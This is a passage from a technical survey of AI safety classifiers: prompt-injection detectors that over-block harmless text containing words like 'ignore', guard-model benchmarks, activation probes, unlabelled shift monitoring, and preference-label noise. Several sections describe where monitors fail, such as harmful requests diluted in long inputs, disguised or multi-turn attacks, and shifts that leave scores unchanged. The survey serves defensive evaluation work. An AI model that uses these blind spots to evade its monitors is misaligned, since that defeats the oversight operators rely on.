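| Lakera Guard | 90.3 | 92.9 | 79.6 | 96.4 | 12.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 16.9 | 39.7 |
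| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 92.2 | 66.0 |
| InjecGuard | 91.2 | 89.4 | 81.4 | 86.4 | 68.3 |

ProtectAI v2 shows the effect of trigger words most clearly. It passed 97 per cent of PINT's harmless texts, but only 76 per cent of NotInject sentences with one trigger word and 46 per cent of those with three. The first three detectors in the table blocked nearly everything in NotInject, but they also blocked more than half of PINT's harmless texts, so trigger words explain only part of their errors. Llama Guard 3, a general guard model, passed almost every NotInject sentence but missed most attacks. NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that flagged nothing would score 100 per cent.

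The three subsets also differ in topic. The number of everyday questions falls from 58 among sentences with one trigger word to 19 among those with three, while the number of technical ones rises from 16 to 41. This change in topic may account for some of the fall in accuracy.

Counterfactual prompts better isolate the effect of a single word. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, inserted either a word common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", or an unrelated technical term of similar length into harmless prompts. The trigger word raised false refusals by up to 50 per cent, while the control word did not. They tested separate detectors as well as language models trained to resist injections. Some of these models had also learned to distrust text that came late in a prompt. Given two harmless exam questions in a row, one version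 of Llama 3 refused 6 per cent of the first questions and 90 per cent of the second.

### General guard models and requests that sound dangerous

General guard models look for harmful content of any kind, so the trigger words in NotInject may not be the ones that mislead them. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 3.5 per cent of sentences with three trigger words, WildGuard 2.7 per cent and IBM's Granite 10.6 per cent. With one trigger word, the figures were 0, 0.9 and 1.8 per cent. ShieldGemma flagged none of the sentences. But in *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guard models on other material, the ShieldGemma models blocked safe content far more often than they missed harmful content. A guard model that handles the word "ignore" well can still overreact to words about violence or drugs.

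XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests for this reaction to single words. According to *PL-Guard* (2026), it contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The safe prompts use alarming words harmlessly, as in a question about how to "kill a process" on a computer. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes them as paired with unsafe prompts. Results on the unsafe prompts matter as much as results on the safe ones. The model in *IndicGuard* (2026) refused none of the safe prompts but handled only 58.6 per cent of the unsafe ones correctly.

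Other guard models strike a better balance between false alarms and missed attacks, though on different tests. In *TRACE*, PolyGuard-8B wrongly flagged 9.1 per cent of safe prompts and missed 9.6 per cent of unsafe ones. LR-Guard, the model in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), wrongly flagged 9.1 per cent and missed 3.3 per cent on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak attempts and harmless prompts that resemble them.

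OR-Bench is a much larger collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Language models wrote the prompts and were also used to filter out harmful ones. *DDOR* (2026) tested this filtering method on labelled prompts and found that it kept 28.3 per cent of the harmful ones as safe and discarded 7.8 per cent of the safe ones. When a guard model blocks a harmful prompt left in such a test set, the block counts as a false positive, so some of the over-blocking measured on OR-Bench may be correct behaviour. The smallest Qwen3Guard model still flagged 75.5 per cent of the safe prompts in *DDOR*'s own validation set, which was checked more strictly.

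### Retraining on harmless sentences with trigger words

Li and Liu's own detector, InjecGuard, also uses DeBERTa-v3. They corrected its reliance on trigger words with a method they call Mitigating Over-defense for Free:

1. They trained the detector on about 76,000 harmless texts and attacks.
2. They gave the trained detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can hardly be an attack, so they treated every token it flagged as one with too much weight.
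3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless sentences using random combinations of one, two or three of these tokens.
4. They added the sentences to the training data and trained a new detector from scratch.

The added sentences lower the weights of the words they contain, as the Wikipedia passages did for toxicity classifiers. "For free" means the method needs no existing collection of over-blocked sentences. But it reduces detection of attacks, as Li and Liu found when they varied the number of added sentences. In the table, "attacks caught" is the average of the rates on PINT and BIPIA.

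| Sentences added | NotInject sentences blocked | Other harmless texts blocked | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 25.4% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 14.0% | 71.1% |

The first 500 sentences reduced false alarms and raised detection. Beyond that, both false alarms and detection fell. If these rates applied to the illustrative traffic above, going from 1,000 to 2,000 sentences would let through about six more attacks and about five more harmless inputs containing the word "ignore". Most operators would probably reject that tradeoff. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on these same test sets, so their final figures may be slightly optimistic.

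An older remedy for spurious correlations reduced the share of NotInject sentences blocked to 13.3 per cent, about as low as the new method did, but it lowered detection more, from 76.0 to 65.5 per cent. Retraining from scratch also helped reduce the share blocked. When Li and Liu instead continued training the existing detector on the new sentences, it still blocked 31.9 per cent of NotInject.

Before adding the harmless sentences, Li and Liu had added 435 attacks in formats such as JSON and CSV, because these were rare in their data. Detection rose from 70.2 to 76.0 per cent, but the share of NotInject sentences blocked also rose, from 24.8 to 35.7 per cent.

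InjecGuard is now called PIGuard because of licensing issues, according to its model card on Hugging Face. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, reports a relative improvement of 30.4 per cent over the best existing model, compared with 30.8 per cent in the 2024 version. The detailed figures here come from the 2024 version, in which the average accuracy across NotInject, other harmless texts and attacks rose from 63.8 per cent for ProtectAI v2 to 83.5 per cent for InjecGuard. Much of the gain came from BIPIA, whose training half was in InjecGuard's training data. On PINT, InjecGuard caught slightly fewer attacks than ProtectAI v2.

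### Harmless text from other sources

Li and Liu used GPT-4o-mini, with similar instructions, to write both the NotInject sentences and the sentences added in training. The detector may therefore have learned that sentences in this style are harmless, which would lower its errors on NotInject more than on real requests. The added sentences also raised accuracy from 87.9 to 91.2 per cent on harmless PINT texts that are easy to mistake for attacks, which is evidence against this explanation. However, this gain is much smaller than the one on NotInject.

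To test the same concern, Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts with security-related language to the training data of two detectors. They then measured false positives on prompts written for the test and on the 872 prompts from public collections.

| | DeBERTa-v3, before | After | DistilBERT, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specially written prompts flagged | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
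| Public prompts flagged | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| F1 on ordinary test texts | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.983 |

The correction did not measurably worsen performance on ordinary texts, but it hardly helped on the prompts closest to real use. Varying the number of added prompts between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference. Adding prompts from the public collections might work better, but Shire and Kim did not try this.

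Raising the threshold would not have solved the problem either, because the DeBERTa detector gave almost a third of the harmless test prompts a score of at least 0.9. At thresholds that kept its F1 score at 0.95 or higher, its false-positive rate on public prompts was at least 22.6 per cent. Single words are only part of the cause. The detector flagged 59 per cent of the public prompts that were phrased like instructions, such as "act as a…", and 25 per cent of the others. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) report in *CAPTURE* that training on examples matched to an application's context reduced both missed attacks and false alarms on their own data, and that the improvement carried over to outside tests.

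Some newer detectors raise fewer false alarms without catching fewer attacks. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on text that AI agents read when they use tools such as calendars and bank accounts. The first column of figures below gives false positives at each detector's normal threshold on harmless outputs from AgentDojo, a simulated test environment for agents. For the other two columns, Liu set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1 per cent of the harmless texts in that test.

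| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 (2024) | 31.9% | 9.5% | 36.0% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 2.1% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 82.2% | 37.7% |

Meta's second Prompt Guard improved on the first in both respects on AgentDojo but caught fewer attacks on BIPIA. It also did less well in Shire and Kim's tests, catching 37 per cent of attacks and flagging 15 per cent of the harmless security-related prompts. PIGuard, which had trained on 1,116 texts from BIPIA, was far ahead on that benchmark, but at its normal threshold it would have stopped 60 per cent of the harmless AgentDojo tasks.

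Some of PIGuard's remaining false alarms have more to do with field labels than with words such as "ignore". It gave the message "Password updated." the maximum score when it arrived as a labelled data field. In another AgentDojo test, removing the field labels cut PIGuard's false positives from 20.0 to 6.7 per cent, and it still caught about 73 per cent of the attacks. But when the threshold was set to allow 1 per cent false positives, it caught only 3 per cent of the attacks, even without the labels.

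## Safety classifiers on inputs unlike their training data

A change of format was enough to upset PIGuard, and a change of length can do as much damage. The effect is easiest to follow in a linear probe. For each token $j$ of an input, the probe takes in the language model's activations, a list of numbers $x_j$. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum for each token and averages the results over all $n$ tokens:

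$$f=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

The weights in $w$ apply to directions in the activations rather than to words. Probes need very little extra compute because the language model already computes the activations.

### Short training examples and million-token inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes on about 3,200 short examples to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. For one test, the team placed attack requests before, after or among whole code repositories, which brought the inputs close to a million tokens. They set each probe's threshold using separate short examples and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

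| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax (sum of several maxima) | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within a sliding window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

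The plain linear probe missed 14 per cent of short attacks and more than 99 per cent of long ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a classifier, missed 6 per cent of the long attacks, and the smaller Flash Lite missed 55 per cent.

The linear probe fails on long inputs because it averages scores across all tokens. Suppose every ordinary token scores −1, every token in a 20-token harmful passage scores 15, and the threshold is zero. In a 200-token input, the passage makes up 10 per cent of the tokens and the average is 0.6. In a 20,000-token input, it makes up 0.1 per cent and the average is −0.98, barely above the −1 of a harmless input. Lowering the threshold to −0.99 would not help in practice, because the probe would flag any harmless repository whose tokens averaged −0.95.

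Attention pooling uses a weighted average instead. The probe learns a second set of weights, $q$, which determines how much each token counts, while $v$ determines its score:

$$f=\frac{\sum_j e^{q^\top x_j}\;v^\top x_j}{\sum_j e^{q^\top x_j}}$$

If each harmful token gets $e^5$, or about 148, times as much weight as an ordinary one, the passage gets 94 per cent of the total weight in the 200-token input. That share falls to 13 per cent at 20,000 tokens and 0.3 per cent at 900,000, so attention delays the dilution but doesn't prevent it.

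Taking the maximum over tokens avoids dilution, since one token at 15 gives a score of 15 however long the input is. But each additional token adds another chance of a false alarm. The last column below assumes that one ordinary token in 100,000 scores above zero by accident, independently of the others.

| Input length | Average score with the passage | Attention score with the passage | False-alarm rate with the maximum |
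|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.60 | 14.1 | 0.2% |
| 20,000 | −0.98 | 1.1 | 18% |
| 900,000 | −1.00 | −0.95 | over 99.9% |

Real probes showed the same trade-off. Two other versions of MultiMax missed no long attacks but flagged 44 and 82 per cent of long harmless inputs. The attention probe raised no false alarms on long inputs but missed 88 per cent of attacks, although the paper at one point attributes its weakness to false alarms.

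The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests combines the two ideas by taking an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then the highest of these averages. A harmful 20-token passage fills a whole window however long the input is, while a single token with an accidentally high score is averaged with nine ordinary ones. With a plain average, one token at 15 among nine at −1 gives 0.6, far below the harmful passage's 15, so a threshold can separate them. Attention weakens this protection if it gives most of the weight to the high-scoring token.

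Training an attention probe on long inputs gave slightly lower error rates on them but cost 22 times as much. Another option is a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending 8 per cent of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

Better pooling solves only the problem of length. The selected probe still missed 26 per cent of attacks that developed over several turns and 42 per cent of attacks that a language model had disguised. The training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks.

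### Probes that learned the format of a dataset

Pooling cannot help if the probe gives weight to the wrong directions. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of seven open language models. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was at least 98.8 per cent on held-out examples from the same collections. On HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful prompts, the probes caught between 0 and 43 per cent. The accuracy of one probe on Llama 3.1 70B fell from 99.4 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

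Grammar may be part of the cause. The two harmful training collections consist mostly of questions, whereas Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe could therefore have done well in training by treating questions as harmful and instructions as harmless. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their controlled experiments are consistent with it.

In these experiments, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of prompts with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63 to 92 per cent of the harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions, these errors largely disappeared. For Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench, the share flagged fell from 79 to 4 per cent. The probes also reacted to trigger words, as prompt-injection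 detectors do, and flagged 40 to 80 per cent of the safe prompts in XSTest.

A naive Bayes model that only counted words and short phrases reached 84 to 100 per cent accuracy, mostly above 95, on examples from the collections it was trained on. Since this wording alone was enough to tell the collections apart, a probe's high score on such examples is weak evidence that it detects harm. The experiments do not show that the probes used the same words, or that the activations lack information about harm. The training data contained few harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so little in training could lower the weight the probes gave to phrasing.

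Probes can transfer well if developers remove such cues from the training data. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. Words in the first examples gave away the label, so the team had the model generate situations first, then requests for each in different tones, lengths and languages. They also trained a word-counting classifier and removed examples that it could label from words such as "trivial". The best probe had an average AUC above 0.95 on development data from outside sources, including medical notes and conversations between people and chatbots.

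The contrast with Wang and colleagues' results may have other causes. Their main experiments used only the activations at the last token, which did consistently badly in McKenzie and colleagues' comparison. McKenzie and colleagues also reported AUC, which measures how well a probe ranks inputs, whereas Wang and colleagues counted verdicts at a fixed threshold. A shift can make the threshold wrong while the ranking stays good. Finally, McKenzie and colleagues' evaluation data was easier than real traffic, because GPT-4o had labelled it and they had left out the ambiguous cases.

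The probe would still be a poor filter on its own. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of harmless inputs, it caught 43 per cent of high-stakes ones, compared with 55 per cent for the best language model. Among 10,000 inputs, 100 of them high-stakes, it would correctly flag 43 and wrongly flag 99. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would be used improved its ranking of inputs.

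Averaging and attention did best in this study, and taking the maximum usually did worse, the opposite of the result for Gemini on long inputs. Whether a conversation is high-stakes tends to depend on all of it, while an attack request can appear in a single passage, so no pooling method suits both tasks.

### Monitoring scores when no labels arrive

Once a guard model is in use, nobody labels most of its inputs, so its accuracy can fall without anyone noticing. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that needs only the model's scores. It stores the first 100 scores as a reference and compares them with the latest 100, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

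$$D=\max_s\left|F_{\text{recent}}(s)-F_{\text{reference}}(s)\right|$$

where $F(s)$ is the share of scores that are at most $s$. If 95 per cent of the reference scores but only 60 per cent of the recent ones are at most 0.2, $D$ is at least 0.35.

The monitor makes a new comparison after every input, so chance will occasionally produce a large $D$. To allow for this, Leong ran the monitor on 50 simulated streams with no shift, recorded the largest $D$ in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of these maxima.

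The main test covered four classifiers and five kinds of shift. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreak prompts from public collections. The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs. In 86.8 per cent of them, the alarm came after the shift had begun and a matching stream without a shift triggered no alarm. The average delay was about 40 inputs with a window of 100, but it varied widely across combinations of classifier and shift. For Llama Guard 3, the delay averaged 94 inputs for prompts rewritten in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, and 28 for prompts with adversarial suffixes.

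The shifted prompts were mostly harmful, so even a guard model that classified all of them correctly would have set off the alarm. An alarm therefore means that the traffic has changed, whether or not accuracy has fallen. Harmless changes can set it off too. When Leong mixed harmless text from five sources, the false-alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3 to 23.4 per cent with the old threshold.

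The monitor can miss small shifts. In a simulation, it detected shifted prompts reliably only when they made up at least about 20 per cent of traffic. A cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect them at 4 per cent of traffic, but needed about 930 inputs to do so.

### Conformal abstention and the weights that collapsed

After an alarm, Leong's system is meant to withhold its verdict on inputs where the guard model is too uncertain. It uses conformal prediction. For each example in a labelled calibration set, the system computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. It then finds the value $\hat q$ that about 90 per cent of these scores do not exceed. For a new input, it scores every possible label in the same way and keeps those with scores of at most $\hat q$. If exactly one label remains, the system gives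 it as the verdict, and otherwise it abstains.

Suppose $\hat q$ is 0.3. If the model gives a request a 0.9 probability of harm, "harmful" has a value of 0.1 and "harmless" a value of 0.9, so the system keeps only "harmful". At a probability of 0.6, the values are 0.4 and 0.6, both above 0.3, so the system keeps neither label and abstains. Coverage, the share of inputs for which the system keeps the correct label, is at least 90 per cent on average if the new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration examples.

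A shift breaks this guarantee. The standard remedy, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues published in 2019, gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic:

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Leong estimated this ratio by training a logistic regression on the guard model's internal representations to tell old inputs from new ones, and limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10. The table shows coverage when the new inputs were paraphrased harmful prompts.

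| Classifier | Before the shift | After the shift | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

Reweighting helped only DeBERTa. The representations contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers per input, and Leong had only a few hundred inputs. With more numbers than inputs, a logistic regression can separate almost any two groups, just as the nuisance features in the simulation by Wager and colleagues could fit any labels. For the other three classifiers, the regression perfectly separated the calibration examples from the new traffic and scored every calibration example as very unlike it. All 300 weights therefore fell to the lower limit of 0.1, and because they were equal, the reweighting had no effect.

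In a control for Text-Moderation, Leong split ordinary traffic at random into two groups, so there was no shift between them. The regression still separated the groups with 94 per cent accuracy on its training inputs but did little better than chance on held-out inputs.

Even the small gains in the last column are partly an artefact of how the formula weights the new input. It gives that input a weight of 1, while the 300 calibration examples together have a weight of only 30. Reaching 90 per cent of the total of 31 therefore requires 279 of the examples, which moves $\hat q$ from the 90th percentile to the 93rd.

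Compressing the representations to 32 numbers before the regression prevented the collapse, but compressing them to 128 did not. With 32 numbers, coverage on jailbreak prompts from public collections rose from 55.5 to 88.5 per cent for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0 to 89.5 per cent for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test the compression on the other shifts.

A more basic problem is that the calibration examples were all harmless and the shifted ones all harmful, and no weighting of harmless examples can show how often a classifier misses harmful ones. High coverage can also be worthless, since a system that always keeps both labels has perfect coverage but never gives a verdict. Leong did not measure how often the tested system abstained.

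### Predicting the errors of a guard model

Another approach is to predict which verdicts are wrong. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, trained linear probes on a guard model's activations to estimate whether each verdict agrees with the operator's written policy. GPT-5-Nano applied the policy to produce the training labels. The system reverses a verdict if its estimated probability of being correct is below one half.

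The method uses one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones. Suppose a direction in the activations corresponds to mentions of weapons. Such mentions make a "safe" verdict more doubtful and an "unsafe" verdict more credible, so the direction's weight should have opposite signs in the two cases. A single linear probe can't do this because it has only one weight for each direction. Separate probes improved agreement with the policy in all 60 paired comparisons.

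| Guard model and dataset | Agreement with policy | Missed unsafe items caught | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4 → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9 → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6 → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0 → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7 → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8 → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3 → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1 → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2 → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8 → 2.6% |
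| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8 → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5 → 2.8% |

The highest catch rate, 81 per cent for Beaver, came with almost five times as many blocked harmless items. Probes that used only the guard model's score or only word counts caught fewer missed items in every comparison, so the gain depends on the activations and word counts cannot fully explain it. In the study by Wang and colleagues, word counts nearly matched the probes.

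All the figures in the table come from new items in the same two datasets, so they do not measure performance under shift. Sandoval and Topcu tested the probes under shift by withholding ten categories of harm from their training and gradually mixing each into Llama Guard 3's traffic. A monitor that tracked how often the probes predicted an error raised an alarm in all 100 runs, when the new category made up a median of 11.5 per cent of the traffic. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor on the plain scores also detected every shift, at a median of 13.4 per cent. It gave no false alarms in 90 streams without a shift, while the probe monitor gave 14.

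The probes' main advantage is that an operator can retrain them with few new labels after an alarm. With 300 new labels per attempt and up to four attempts, the updated probes met the acceptance standard in 79 of 100 cases. But the standard allowed a loss of up to five percentage points, and only 44 of the 79 updates raised the share of unsafe items the probes caught. Many of the others may have passed because the probes needed little repair.

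An operator who buys a guard model as a service usually cannot read its activations. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, therefore used external models that take only the text and the guard's verdict. It held out each of 13 datasets in turn, so every test involved an unfamiliar kind of input. The external models included GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt, a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 fine-tuned for the task, and a small network that used a numerical summary of the text.

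The table gives the accuracy after reversing every verdict the external model predicts is wrong. For GPT-5.4, it shows the best of three prompting methods.

| Guard model | Alone | With GPT-5.4 | Datasets improved by GPT-5.4 | With Phi-4 | With small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 11 of 13 | 73% | 73% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 6 of 13 | 76% | 71% |
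| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 9 of 13 | 76% | 70% |

The guard models' accuracy is low mainly because they miss between 46 and 59 per cent of attacks on average. Several of the datasets contain prompt injections, which general guard models often miss. Much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 classifying the text better than a far smaller guard model does. If so, an operator who can afford to run GPT-5.4 on every input might use it as the classifier.

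Distribution shift also affects error predictors. On familiar data, the confidence of Sandoval and Topcu's probes differed from their accuracy by about one percentage point on average. On the datasets held out from Phi-4's training, the difference was 21 to 23 points. An operator who estimated a guard model's accuracy by averaging Phi-4's predictions could therefore be far off.

The ranking was more reliable than the percentages. Faulkner and colleagues ranked the verdicts by predicted correctness and kept only the highest-ranked. The best rankings let them keep 24 to 36 per cent of verdicts with an error rate of at most 10 per cent, whereas accepting every verdict gave error rates of 33 to 44 per cent. The operator would still need another way to decide the remaining 64 to 76 per cent.

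### Shifts that leave the scores unchanged

Suppose a new kind of harmful request grows to 5 per cent of traffic, and the guard model gives these requests the same low scores as harmless ones. The distribution of scores does not change, so Leong's monitor does not detect the shift and the abstention step never starts. Leong found a similar result in a small test with 22 harmful prompts that had been altered to get low scores from DeBERTa. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs.

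Sandoval and Topcu's probes can detect such requests only if their activations differ from those of harmless requests in a direction that the probes already associate with errors. When they introduced several new categories one after another, two of their five series ended with a category that raised no alarm. They collected no new labels without an alarm, so they could not tell whether the missed shifts had done any harm. An external model such as GPT-5.4 may detect requests that the guard model misses, but it can also miss the same ones. If the operator changes the policy, the correct labels change while the texts, activations and scores stay the same, so a monitor without labels under the new policy cannot detect the change.

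The remaining check is to label a random sample of the inputs that the guard model passed. If one in 100 of them is harmful, a sample of 300 has about a 5 per cent chance of containing no harmful inputs. If one in 1,000 is harmful, that chance is 74 per cent, and the operator would need about 3,000 labels to reduce it to 5 per cent. Human reviewers cannot make this check where privacy rules forbid people to read the inputs, which is the situation Faulkner and colleagues designed CorrectGuard for.

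## Errors and disagreement in human preference labels

Checking a model against a labelled sample works only if the labels are right. Reward models depend on human labels even more than guard models do, because a better answer is often defined only as the one people prefer. Some labels are wrong because of slips, ignorance or shared habits. Others only look wrong, because the annotator's preferences differ from most people's. A correction designed for one of these problems can make another worse.

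### Estimates of the error rate

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the share of wrong labels in five public datasets with the open-source program Cleanlab. Cleanlab needs a classifier that predicts each example's label after training on other examples. In its standard form, Cleanlab flags an example if the classifier gives the opposite label a higher probability than it gives that label, on average, for examples that have it.

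| Dataset | What the label records | Who labelled | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness rating | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Overall rating | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Preferred answer of two | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | Reddit comment with more votes | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

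A flag means that the classifier and the label disagree, and either could be wrong. Random guessing would disagree with about half the labels, which is close to the figure for SHP. Pan and colleagues do not describe the classifier they used. The public HH-RLHF training set has 160,800 pairs, exactly half the number of samples in the table, so they probably treated each answer as a separate example, labelled chosen or rejected. A mediocre answer that beat a terrible one would then count as good, and a classifier given only the mediocre answer would disagree with the label, even though the annotator had made no mistake.

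Agreement between annotators is a more direct measure. Long Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the annotators for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed on about 73 per cent of comparisons. In the same year, Anthropic reported about 63 per cent agreement between its researchers and the crowdworkers who labelled HH-RLHF. If every pair has one right answer and two annotators err independently at the same rate $e$, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$. Agreement of 73 per cent then implies an error rate of 16 per cent, and 63 per cent implies 25 per cent. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37 per cent. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that 20 to 40 per cent of pairs in modern datasets may be wrong or inconsistent.

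These ranges overlap, but none of the figures separates errors from differences of opinion. Agreement rates also miss every mistake that two annotators share.

### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that a dataset with one winner per prompt discards valid answers. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which can be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They collected three answers to each of 107 prompts and had three Malaysian participants, from a pool of 20, mark each answer as acceptable or not. For 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support.

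That count alone does not show that the participants held several views. They accepted 625 of 963 answers (65 per cent). If every rating had been an independent random draw with that chance of acceptance, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence because, according to Chua and colleagues, they gave coherent local, practical or cultural grounds for answers that a single-winner rule would discard.

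Asking the same person again is another way to separate opinions from noise, since a real preference should persist. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, distinguish four sources of a recorded choice: the annotator may have no opinion, form one on the spot from whatever stands out, respond to a flaw in the questionnaire, or have a stable preference. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Any removal of annotators would change some majorities, but they also found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, so it would not average out as random slips do.

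Repeated labeling may not reveal that annotators interpret the instructions differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, yet each can label consistently. Clearer instructions would help more here than extra labels.

### Errors on pairs that are hard to judge

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of answers. In 900 of them, one answer is plainly off topic. In the other 100, both answers are on topic but one contains a subtle factual error. Annotators mislabel 50 pairs in total. The table gives the weights that best fit the labels if each feature is either present or absent.

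| Where the 50 errors fall | Weight on staying on topic | Weight on factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random: 45 obvious pairs, 5 subtle ones | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| All on subtle pairs | Grows without limit | 0 |

Both datasets are 95 per cent correct, but only the subtle pairs contain evidence about accuracy. Mislabelling half of those pairs cancels out that evidence, as it did for the rare chemical.

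The Bradley–Terry model already predicts more errors when two answers are nearly equal in quality, which is different from a pair being hard to judge. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) extends the model by giving each annotator $a$ a level of commitment $\theta_a$. The probability of choosing answer A over B is then $\sigma(\theta_a(r_A-r_B))$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the answers' scores. Halving $\theta_a$ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the share of correct choices from 98 to 88 per cent when the scores differ by four points, and from 62 to 56 per cent when they differ by half a point. If all annotators have the same $\theta_a$, low commitment only shrinks every feature weight by the same factor.

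The factual error is more damaging because the true gap is large and annotators cannot see it. Simulations often leave out such errors. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), for example, annotators say which of two pairs shows the clearer preference, and simulated errors occur mainly when the two are about equally clear. The method was robust to these errors, but they do little harm anyway.

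### A lean towards longer answers

Annotators who cannot judge a pair usually still have to choose. Suppose they judge quality correctly in 60 per cent of pairs and, in the other 40 per cent, pick the longer answer 70 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the longer answer is better exactly half the time. The longer answer then wins in

$$0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.7=58\text{ per cent}$$

of pairs, although length has no relation to quality. Annotators are wrong in 12 per cent of pairs when the longer answer is better and in 28 per cent when the shorter one is, an average of 20 per cent.

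Let a reward model have one feature for quality and one for length, each equal to 1 or −1 depending on which answer has the advantage. Its weights must satisfy

$$\sigma(w_q+w_\ell)=0.88,\qquad \sigma(w_q-w_\ell)=0.72$$

which gives $w_q\approx1.47$ and $w_\ell\approx0.52$. Length gets more than a third of the weight of quality. If annotators had made the same 20 per cent of errors at random, the weights would be 1.39 and 0.

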